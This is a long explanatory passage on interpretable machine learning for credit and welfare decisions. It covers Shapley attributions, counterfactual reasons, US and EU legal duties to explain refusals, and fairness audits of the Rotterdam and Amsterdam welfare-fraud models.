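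*TabArena* ranks the models with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win ten times out of eleven. The rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that beat an additive model by 0.001 on every dataset would get a far higher rating, even though the difference would be too small for most banks to notice.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues reported the size of the differences. They used a 2022 survey of 442,067 American adults to train ten models to identify those who said they had been told they had had a heart attack. The table shows the AUC of five of the models.

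| Model | 39 variables | 37 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The first column includes two variables, a chest scan and a diagnosis of heart disease, that often result from a heart attack or its diagnosis. They make a model look better than it would be in use, as the reminder letters did in the bank's old loan files. Removing them lowered every model's performance by about 0.05. Keeping only the 15 variables that people could report without a clinician's help lowered it by another 0.02. Replacing the best foundation model with the explainable boosting machine lowered performance by 0.001. TabPFN v2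 was at a disadvantage because it could use only samples of 10,000 past cases at a time. The explainable boosting machine also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took over 19 minutes.

The choice of variables therefore mattered much more than the form of the model. But simple models did well on this dataset. Even logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best result, so a more complicated form could hardly improve on it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an unreadable model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. Out of 1,000 pairs of cases with different outcomes, the unreadable model would rank about 17 more correctly than the additive model. The paper describes this as a real loss and suggests that developers could keep the more accurate model and explain it afterwards.

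*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it helps with choosing among them. Across 216 datasets, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did well at predicting quantities such as prices. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset didn't show which would be, so Ana's bank would have to try several.

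### Where the cost is real and how to measure it

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many variables. This is clearest in images. Shifting a picture of a 7 by one pixel changes the brightness of many pixels, but the picture still shows a 7. A curve for the brightness of one pixel cannot capture this, nor can a heat map for a pair of pixels. Similarly, one word can change the meaning of a whole paragraph, and the shape of a beat in a raw heart trace matters more than the voltage at any one instant. Neural networks have a large advantage on such data because they build their own variables. A developer can instead calculate readable summaries first, such as a child's average pulse, or train a network to predict named concepts before it predicts the outcome. Both approaches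 are limited by the quality of the summaries or concepts.

For data in a table, a developer can measure for herself how much performance she loses by limiting the model. She should first remove variables that can hide the differences between models, like the chest scan in the heart survey. Then, before she sees any results, she should decide how large a loss the bank would accept. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set their limit at 0.005 in advance and tested whether the explainable boosting machine stayed within it.

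Both models need equal effort, because a carefully tuned scorecard will look good against a black box with default settings, and the reverse is just as misleading. On a small dataset, the winner may depend on which cases end up in the test set, so the comparison needs repeating. For datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases, *TabArena* splits the data into three parts, tests on each part in turn, and does this ten times with different splits. Finally, testing the models on data from a later year shows whether the ranking holds when the data change. The heart models' performance changed by less than 0.002 when the researchers applied them to the 2023 survey without retraining.

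An AUC averages over every possible threshold, but the bank uses only one. The developer should express the difference between the models as the number of decisions that would change, both overall and for each group of applicants. Suppose that, with the same number of approvals, the black box would prevent 40 more defaults a year among 10,000 applicants than the simpler model. If a trial shows that officers find errors in the simpler model, such as late bookings, the manager can compare those errors with the 40 defaults. She may also learn that most of the 40 come from one pair of variables, which the developer can add to the additive model as a heat map.

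## Explaining a single decision by its variables

Whichever model the manager picks, her staff will have to explain individual refusals. One way to do this is attribution, which divides a score among the variables. The best-known form uses the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the earnings of a joint venture among its partners. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called SHAP as the most widely adopted way of applying his idea to models.

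An attribution needs a starting point, which here is the average applicant at Ana's bank. That applicant scores 35 and Ana scores 12, so her variables must account for a difference of −23. We can divide up this difference by starting with the average applicant's values and replacing them with Ana's one at a time. Raising debt payments from 20% of income to 30% lowers the score by 10 points, cutting years in the job from 5 to 3 lowers it by 8, and raising missed payments from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by 5. These changes are Ana's Shapley values, and they sum to −23.

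Shapley values differ from the points in Ana's file. Her three years in the job add 12 points to her total, but their Shapley value is −8 because the average applicant gets 20 points for the same variable. An officer who doesn't know this could easily read the −8 as a penalty for having a job.

In a linear model, the order of the swaps makes no difference. It does when variables interact. Suppose the model took another 4 points off anyone who spends more than 25% of income on debts and has been in the job for less than four years. Ana would then score 8. If the debt payments go in first, the 4 points disappear only when the job years follow, so the job years get the blame. In the opposite order, the debt payments do. Shapley's solution is to average over every possible order:

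φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of variable i and n is the number of variables. The sum runs over every set S of the other variables, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The model gives the score v(S) when the variables in S have Ana's values and the rest have average values. The part with the factorials (3! means 3 × 2 × 1) is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. With three variables there are six orders, and the calculation for debt payments looks like this.

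| Variables already set to Ana's values | Share of orders | Change when her debt payments go in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | −10 |
| Years in job | 1/6 | −14 |
| Missed payments | 1/6 | −10 |
| Both | 1/3 | −14 |

The weighted average is −12. The same method gives −10 for the job years and −5 for the missed payment, so it splits the extra 4 points equally between the two interacting variables. The three values again add up to the whole difference, this time from 35 to 8.

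Every additional variable doubles the number of sets of variables. The system that blocks suspicious payments has 87 variables, so a full calculation would need about 8 × 10²⁵ sets per variable. Software therefore uses either shortcuts that suit a particular type of model or a random sample of the sets. With a random sample, two runs can give slightly different explanations of the same decision.

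The result also depends on whom the software compares Ana with. Suppose that applicants who only just got a loan had, on average, two years in the job, debt payments of 18% and one missed payment, for a score of 20. Compared with them, Ana's debt payments lower her score by 12 points, her years in the job raise it by 4 and her missed payment makes no difference. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first explains why she scored below a typical applicant, while the second explains why she fell short of people who got a loan, which is closer to what she wants to know.

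### When two variables carry the same information

Suppose the bank adds a variable for how many years an applicant's salary has been paid into an account there. All past applicants opened their accounts when they started their jobs, so in the old files this number always equals the years in the job. Training could now split the weight of 4 between the two variables as 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or even 10 and −6, because any pair that adds up to 4 gives every past applicant the same score.

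Suppose it chooses 2 and 2. Ana still scores 12, but her job years now account for only −4 and the salary payments for another −4. The missed payment, at −5, now counts against her more than her job years do. If the bank tells refused applicants their two main reasons, Ana's letter will now give the missed payment instead of her short time in the job, even though the bank would have given every past applicant the same score.

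So far, the different weights have changed only the explanation, but they can also change the decision. Suppose a new applicant, Eva, has the same job years, debts and missed payment as Ana, but her salary goes to another bank, so her value for the new variable is zero. With weights of 4 and 0 she scores 12. With 2 and 2 she scores 6, and with 10 and −6 she scores 30 and gets the loan. The past data could not have revealed this difference, because they contain no applicant like her. An overseer who finds two variables that have always matched should ask how the model scores applicants for whom they differ.

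Encoding also creates redundant variables. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker: yes" and another for "smoker: no". The explanation for a patient with a low risk of lung cancer may count her not smoking twice, once in each column. Or it may give nearly all the credit to one column and almost none to the other, for no reason that a patient could understand.

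The usual remedy is to add the contributions together, as with the child-welfare screeners' age bands. For Ana, job years and salary payments total −8 under all three pairs of weights, which is reassuring. But the total does not show which pair the model uses, and that choice will decide Eva's application.

### Two ways to fill in the missing values

To calculate v(S), the software must substitute values for the variables that are not in S. The simplest choice is to use the average applicant's values. Many programs instead draw values from past applicants' records and average the resulting scores, which they can do in two ways.

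Marginal Shapley values draw an applicant's missing values from all applicants, regardless of which values are already known. Conditional Shapley values draw them only from applicants who share the known values. If it is known that Ana has been in her job for three years, the marginal method still draws her years of salary payments from all applicants, which gives five on average. The conditional method gives three, because everyone in the old files with three years in the job also had three years of salary payments.

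The table shows Ana's results, assuming that the time someone has spent in a job is unrelated to their debts and missed payments.

| Weights on job years and salary payments | Marginal values | Conditional values | Eva's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | −8 and 0 | −4 and −4 | 12 |
| 2 and 2 | −4 and −4 | −4 and −4 | 6 |
| 10 and −6 | −20 and +12 | −4 and −4 | 30 |

The conditional values are the same in every row because each variable can be worked out from the other. Whichever variable is added first accounts for the whole −8, and each is added first in half of the orders. In the top row, this assigns half the effect to a variable that the formula multiplies by zero.

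Marginal values describe how the formula responds to each input, while conditional values describe how much each fact about Ana helps predict her score. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses marital status needs marginal values, since conditional ones could give marital status a share merely because married applicants tend to be older. For the same reason, conditional values are useful for finding proxies. In the town where the benefits office checked everyone who wasn't fluent, a conditional calculation that included group membership would give it a large share, even though the rule doesn't use it.

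Marginal values have a weakness too. To compute them, the software runs the model on records that no real person could have. Carrillo and colleagues encountered this problem with their poverty estimates. In a household survey, a child skips every question about work, so a record that combines a child's age with an adult's answers about work is impossible. The model's training data contained no such records, so its output for one may be badly wrong, yet the explanation partly depends on that output. Carrillo and colleagues judged the problem severe for 10 of the 14 explanation methods they reviewed and moderate for the other four, which include Shapley values.

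As a remedy, they drew replacement values from real records and, after changing a variable such as age or sex, drew the next values only from people of the new age or sex. They also considered changing two variables at a time, which preserves some of the links between variables but takes longer to compute. Such methods fall between marginal and conditional values and have some of the drawbacks of both. For an officer who has to tell Ana what the bank's formula did, marginal values for sensible groups of variables seem the better choice, provided that the most closely related variables are grouped together.

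### How encoding changes an explanation

Hwang and colleagues tested how changing the form of a variable affects an explanation. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and trained a boosted-tree model to predict who earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age first, with a value of 0.99. The researchers then grouped the ages into 12 bands of equal width and gave the explanation software the median age in each band. Age fell to fifth place, with a value of 0.37, even though they had not changed the model or the SHAP software.

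Replacing an exact age with a band can make age count for less in an explanation, because the band is less distinctive. An age of 30 stands out in a set of mostly older borrowers, while "under 50" describes many of them. In a second dataset, about public health insurance, age became negligible in the explanation for a 22-year-old once a band hid how young the person was.

The same can happen to Ana. Suppose the explanation software puts her in a band for people with less than six years in the job, where the median is four years. Her job years now account for −4 points and count for less than the missed payment. The contributions lead from 35 to 16 instead of 12, but 16 is still a refusal. Hwang and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it adds up to the decision the model made. This one would pass that test, as did both explanations in their age example.

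In other experiments they retrained the model on banded ages each time. Age then moved by up to 20 places in some people's rankings, and where it had been the most important variable, it often fell by three to five places. These shifts are harder to interpret because a model trained on different data may actually rely less on age. On average, age mattered more when the bands were narrower. Its rank also changed much more for people in one age band than for others.

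The apparent importance of race also depended on how it was encoded. Developers often merge small categories, and some ways of merging them brought that importance close to zero. The researchers tested only one type of model on two sets of census data, so the shifts may be larger or smaller with other models or data, but Ana's example shows that even the simplest model can be affected. A lender that wanted to conceal its use of a protected characteristic could exploit this, and Hwang and colleagues recommend that auditors examine both the model and how the company prepared its data.

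### What to check before relying on an explanation

Most of these problems do not show in the explanation. A chart with three bars looks the same whether the software used three years or a band. An overseer can ask for the following.

- The starting score plus all the contributions should equal the score in the file. For Ana that means 12, and a total of 16 is a reason to send the explanation back.
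- The screen should name the comparison group. If Ana's main reasons change when the software compares her with people who just passed, the officer should know.
- The developer should state whether the values are marginal or conditional, and what kinds of impossible records the calculation may have included.
- Variables that nearly always move together should appear as a group, with a note on how the model treats people for whom they differ.
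- An auditor should receive the original values as well as the prepared ones, and rerun some explanations without bands or with different ones. If the order of the reasons changes, nobody should attach much importance to it.
- If the software samples, a second run should produce the same main reasons.
- The officer should be able to change an entry and see the model's new score.

The last check can correct a common misreading of Shapley values. Ana would gain 10 points by having her one missed payment removed, not the 5 she might expect from its Shapley value of −5. Removing it takes her from one missed payment to none, while the Shapley value compares her with an average of half a missed payment.

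### Reasons owed to applicants in the United States

In the United States, people refused credit have had a right to specific reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes legislative history that describes applicants who would benefit from learning that the problem was a recent change of employment or "already over-extended" finances. Either reason could apply to Ana. Lawmakers also expected that having to give reasons would make lenders less inclined to discriminate and let applicants correct mistakes.

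A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the qualifying score, such as "you scored 12 and needed 20", isn't enough.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that a lender must give reasons based on factors it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one. It must give the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

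The commentary suggests two ways to select the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. For a linear model, these differences from the average are the Shapley values calculated above, with different comparison groups. Ana's bank could therefore list debt payments, job tenure and missed payments in its letter to her, or only debt payments. The regulation accepts either method, but the shorter letter would give her no reason to look for the bank's late booking.

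Under another part of the commentary, the reasons given to an applicant who fails on the score must come from the score. If she passes and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. If her score falls in a grey zone between passing and failing, and an officer refuses her after a review, the letter must draw on both. An officer who turns someone down therefore has to record their own reasons, because the software cannot supply them.

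The CFPB withdrew two circulars on lenders' use of complicated models on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it had told lenders that they could not use an algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A note added that post-hoc explanations are approximations. Lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, the note said, and may not be able to do so with less interpretable models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB had warned lenders against ticking items on its sample forms that didn't match the real reasons.

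Most of what the withdrawn circulars required still applies, because it was already in the Act, the regulation and the commentary. None of these exempts a lender whose model is hard to understand. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's explicit statement that there is no such exemption, along with its note on validating post-hoc explanations. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the letters. One of them removes the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination if it harmed one group much more than others. This probably makes the reasons in the letter more important to a refused applicant, because she has fewer other ways to challenge the decision under the regulation.

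An attribution list comes close to meeting the American rules, partly because they require so little. The lender could name the factors in order of size and leave out the numbers. The main risk is redundancy. Suppose a large model uses five overlapping measures of an applicant's debts. Each might rank below fourth place, and a letter listing the top four factors would then omit debt, even if the five measures together were the main reason for the refusal. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't specify how to count overlapping variables, so a careful lender would group them before ranking.

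### Reasons owed to people in the European Union

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating company, found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached this result, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had led the operator to refuse her.

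An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. A second court then appointed an expert to say what the customer should receive. The expert said she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value, which are bands like the ones that altered the explanations above. The expert also said she should receive a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had described its method truthfully.

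Legal scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives anyone a right to an explanation, a dispute Nannini summarises in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*. Some derived such a right from the duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Others replied that an explanation is mentioned only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself, and that people had a right only to general information about the system.

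On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty.

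According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to such information.

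The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court had held in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. A bank would probably still have the duty if an officer merely passed on the score, but it might not if the officer actually examined each file. The ruling interprets Article 22 as it stood in February 2025. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so a lender should check which version is in force.

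Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap for decisions that involve a person. It applies when an organisation relies on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit model, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides for one. Article 14, by contrast, concerns what overseers must be able to do. It is unclear whether Ana could rely on Article 86 before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027.

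An attribution list is less likely to satisfy European law than American law. Ana can see from "Debt payments −10, years in job −8, missed payments −5" which data the bank used and how much each counted. But she would also need to know that the numbers start from 35, that she needed 20, and what would happen if one of her figures changed. The loan formula is simple, with only three variables, so the bank could probably satisfy the Court by showing her the sum and explaining it in plain words, but a bank that uses hundreds of decision trees doesn't have this option.

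The list must also accurately explain the decision. The Austrian customer received a favourable score but an unfavourable decision, and a simple check of whether the explanation led to that decision would have exposed the mismatch.

### Reasons that tell people what would have changed the result

A counterfactual reason describes a change in the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. Ana needs 8 more points, and in a linear model an officer can find how much any one variable would have to change by dividing 8 by that variable's weight.

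| Change | New score | When Ana could achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 22 | At once, if she can prove that she paid on time |
| Debt payments of 22% of income | 20 | Once she has paid off some of her debts |
| Five years in the job | 20 | In two years |
| Four years in the job and debt payments of 26% | 20 | In one year |

Ana should look at the missed payment first, even though it ranks last among her Shapley values. Those values measure how far she is from the average applicant, which has little to do with how easily she could reach the pass mark.

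A decision usually has many possible counterfactual reasons, and someone has to choose which to show. Software often looks for the smallest change, but Carrillo and colleagues point out that distance is hard to define when variables have different units and types. For example, two more years in a job and 8 percentage points of debt payments have no obvious common scale. Carrillo and colleagues also note that finding the closest change can take too long, that the result may describe an impossible situation, and that some counterfactuals are unreliable. Nannini cites researchers who found that existing tools have difficulty producing the contrastive and counterfactual explanations that the law calls for. In an additive model, by contrast, an officer could read the necessary change off a curve.

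Redundant variables also distort explanations of single decisions. If job years and salary payments each have a weight of 2, a program that changes one variable at a time would calculate that Ana needs seven years in her job. Two more years would be enough, because her salary payments would continue too. The table's figure of 20 points is also too low for that case, because her missed payment would have dropped out of the two-year window by then and she would score 30.

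A counterfactual reason can also be true but leave out something important. Suppose the model also took 5 points off everyone in Ana's district, and she had scored 7. The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with debt payments of 17%. Neither she nor a regulator who saw only the letter would learn that her address had counted against her. An attribution list would include the district. The bank could also mention the two-year wait and leave out the payment that Ana could dispute today.

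Ana should therefore receive the main factors and every change in a single factor that would have been enough to get her the loan. The auditor needs the full attribution, with the comparison group and the form of each variable. American law does not require the bank to tell Ana any of the changes, and the European ruling only suggests that telling her may be appropriate. A lender that includes them should state how long they will remain valid. If the bank raises the pass mark to 25 before Ana returns, proving that she paid on time will bring her to only 22 points, and she will still be refused.

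## Auditing the whole model: two Dutch welfare systems

Ana can learn from a letter why the bank refused her, but not how its model treats other applicants. An auditor has to find that out, and two Dutch cities have given outsiders an unusually good chance to do so. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the models that Rotterdam and Amsterdam built to select people on welfare for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. In Rotterdam, they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. People there have lost some or all of their benefits over small errors.

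| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam (Smart Check) |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | About 30,000 current recipients | New applicants |
| Variables | 315 | 15 |
| Form | 500 boosted trees, each asking up to nine questions | Explainable boosting machine, an additive model with readable curves |
| Target | Whether an investigation found a breach of the rules | Whether an application was worth investigating |
| Used on real cases | From 2017 to 2021 | In a pilot of about three months in 2023 |
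| What the auditors received | Model, code and training records without outcomes | Model, code and group totals with outcomes |

### Reading the list of variables

An auditor can start with the list of variables, before anyone runs the model. Rotterdam's list included age, gender, neighbourhood, psychological problems, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' opinions, even comments on a person's appearance. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a report by an independent ethics committee, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) explain that the data recorded free-text notes only as present or absent, so a compliment and a complaint had the same value. Another variable had numerical codes for 265 languages. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted that it didn't know what that code meant.

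In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (2025), van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes also found that the list of variables included nothing about how much benefit a person received or whether she met the conditions for it, and little about behaviour apart from missed appointments. Several variables recorded good reasons for not working, such as illness. The researchers argue that the city could have recognised the bias from the list alone, before it used the model.

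El Aazani and colleagues could judge 17 of the variables just by reading the list. They accepted only six, including age, missed appointments and reminders to send in documents, and rejected the other 11, including postcode, gender, ADHD, number of children and assertiveness. But the list doesn't show how much the model relies on each variable. For example, it includes whether a person was single, and the auditors had to run the model to find that this made little difference.

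Reading the list of variables can also give false reassurance. Age, which the committee accepted, was by far the most important variable in Rotterdam's model, and being young raised the score. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Amsterdam left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and used variables such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its first model still put people from abroad at a disadvantage, even though no variable on the list looks alarming.

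Rotterdam's changes to its list of variables had a similar weakness. Van Schie and colleagues report that in 2021 the city removed the variable "woman", along with several on language and health. But it kept the number of children and the mother's age when her first child was born, which probably reveals who is a woman.

### Examining the label and the past cases

The auditor next has to find out what the label means and how past cases got their labels. Rotterdam labeled cases "fraud" or "no fraud", but it counted honest mistakes as fraud. About half of the people in the training data were labeled "fraud", compared with about 21% of recipients the city investigated at random.

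The gap arose because the city had chosen most cases in other ways. Some came from anonymous tips, and others from campaigns against one group, such as all the young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports shows how this could distort a model even if nobody intended to discriminate. If tips uncover more fraud than campaigns do, and women come to the city's attention mostly through tips, the model will associate being a woman with fraud, although the difference comes from how the city found its cases. Rotterdam also added people chosen by the model to the training data, so one year's selections could influence the next year's model.

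Amsterdam trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model would reproduce that bias and still look accurate when the city tested it against similar judgements.

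All of this came from documents and training data. It would have been just as true of a model with three variables and whole-number weights, and reading that model's formula wouldn't have revealed it.

### Changing one variable for every record

To find out what a model does with its variables, the auditor has to run it. The simplest comparison is statistical parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

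P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

If the shares differ, gender may be responsible, or women may differ from men in other ways that affect the score. Controlled statistical parity compares people who are alike in every other respect, written here as C:

P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

A real man and woman hardly ever match on all 314 other variables, so the auditors made two copies of the Rotterdam records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. They counted a person as flagged if the score reached the top tenth of scores in the original training data.

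| Characteristic | Comparing people as they are | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women score 0.01 higher on average | Women score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parenthood | Parents appear in the top tenth almost 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest | With one child, 1.09 times as often |
| Dutch language requirement | People who haven't met it are almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely as people who met it 720 days earlier |

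For parents, most of the difference came from other variables that tend to go with having children, such as past relationships. For women, other variables partly hid the effect of gender. When the auditors repeated the test on synthetic records that imitated the real ones, the model flagged men slightly more often overall, even though changing the gender in a record from man to woman still raised the score. An auditor who compared only the shares flagged could have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

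For this test, the auditors had to keep each edited record consistent. A record that lists someone as a parent, for example, can't also list zero children, and the auditors found more than 130 such rules. The city had also split the district of residence into nine yes/no columns, which the auditors had to change together. Some edited records still described unlikely people, such as a 60-year-old with a small child, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

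The auditors also changed several variables at once and found that the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother with money problems as a single Dutch man. They had chosen traits they already knew raised the score, so this figure shows how much two people's scores could differ and is less informative about typical recipients.

This step didn't require an interpretable model. The auditors could run the 500 trees even though nobody can read that many, and they knew what most of the columns meant. With Amsterdam's model, an auditor could read the effect of a change off a curve. But the test works only for variables the model uses. Smart Check had no column for nationality, so auditors couldn't vary it, and any bias against foreigners had to come through proxies.

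Neither form of parity depends on whether the people flagged had broken the rules. If parents made more mistakes on their forms, a useful model would flag more parents. Rotterdam withheld the outcomes for individual recipients on privacy grounds, so the auditors couldn't tell whether its model made more errors about one group than another. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025) reused the synthetic data and had the same problem.

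Rotterdam did disclose the model's overall performance, which its own evaluation put at 50% better than selecting people at random. If random checks find a breach in 21 out of 100 cases, checks on people the model selected would find about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve, called the results "essentially random guessing". Her description seems a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but about two thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

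### Comparing errors between groups

In Amsterdam, the auditors could compare the model's flags with outcomes. Lighthouse Reports published four rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the city's first model. We can use these rates to work out what happened to 1,000 people in each group.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
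| Flagged, but not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

The four rates combine these numbers in different ways.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | How many people in the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | Of those not worth investigating, how many does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
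| False positive share | Of the whole group, how many does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many does it flag wrongly? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The measures conflict because the groups differed in how many applications were worth investigating, 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The measure it chose is the product of two others:

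false positive share = false positive rate × share not worth investigating

If the city had also brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.70%, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants, because only 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. A non-Dutch person with a flawless application would still have been more likely to be investigated than a Dutch person with one.

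Reducing a model's bias by one definition can increase it by another, but Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that it always will. A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody, so the two groups would have equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates, though they would still differ in the share flagged. For a model that makes mistakes, equalising one measure will usually leave a gap in another, so someone has to decide which gap matters more. That depends on what a flag leads to. El Aazani and colleagues, for example, would allow more variables if a flag led to an offer of help.

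All four rates depend on the label. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 flags counted as correct were wrong, and the bias was worse than the figures show.

### Reweighting, the pilot and the decision to stop

Amsterdam had tested its first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds that it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do. They were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

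To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose 60 out of 100 non-Western cases and 40 out of 100 Western cases have the label "investigation worthy". If each of the 60 non-Western cases with the label counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 without it counts as 1.25, the two sets have equal weight. Reversing these weights for the Western cases balances that group too, so the weighted data no longer contain a link between nationality and the label.

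This worked on the test data, where the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still treat migrant women unfairly even if migrants as a whole did better. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had already persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

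The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications and ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city. The model's bias reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

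The auditors could partly explain the extra investigations. The city flagged everyone who scored above 0.56, and a model trained on data in which half the cases were worth investigating will give high scores to too many ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The auditors found the reversal harder to explain, though chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

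Some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this difficult to accept. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

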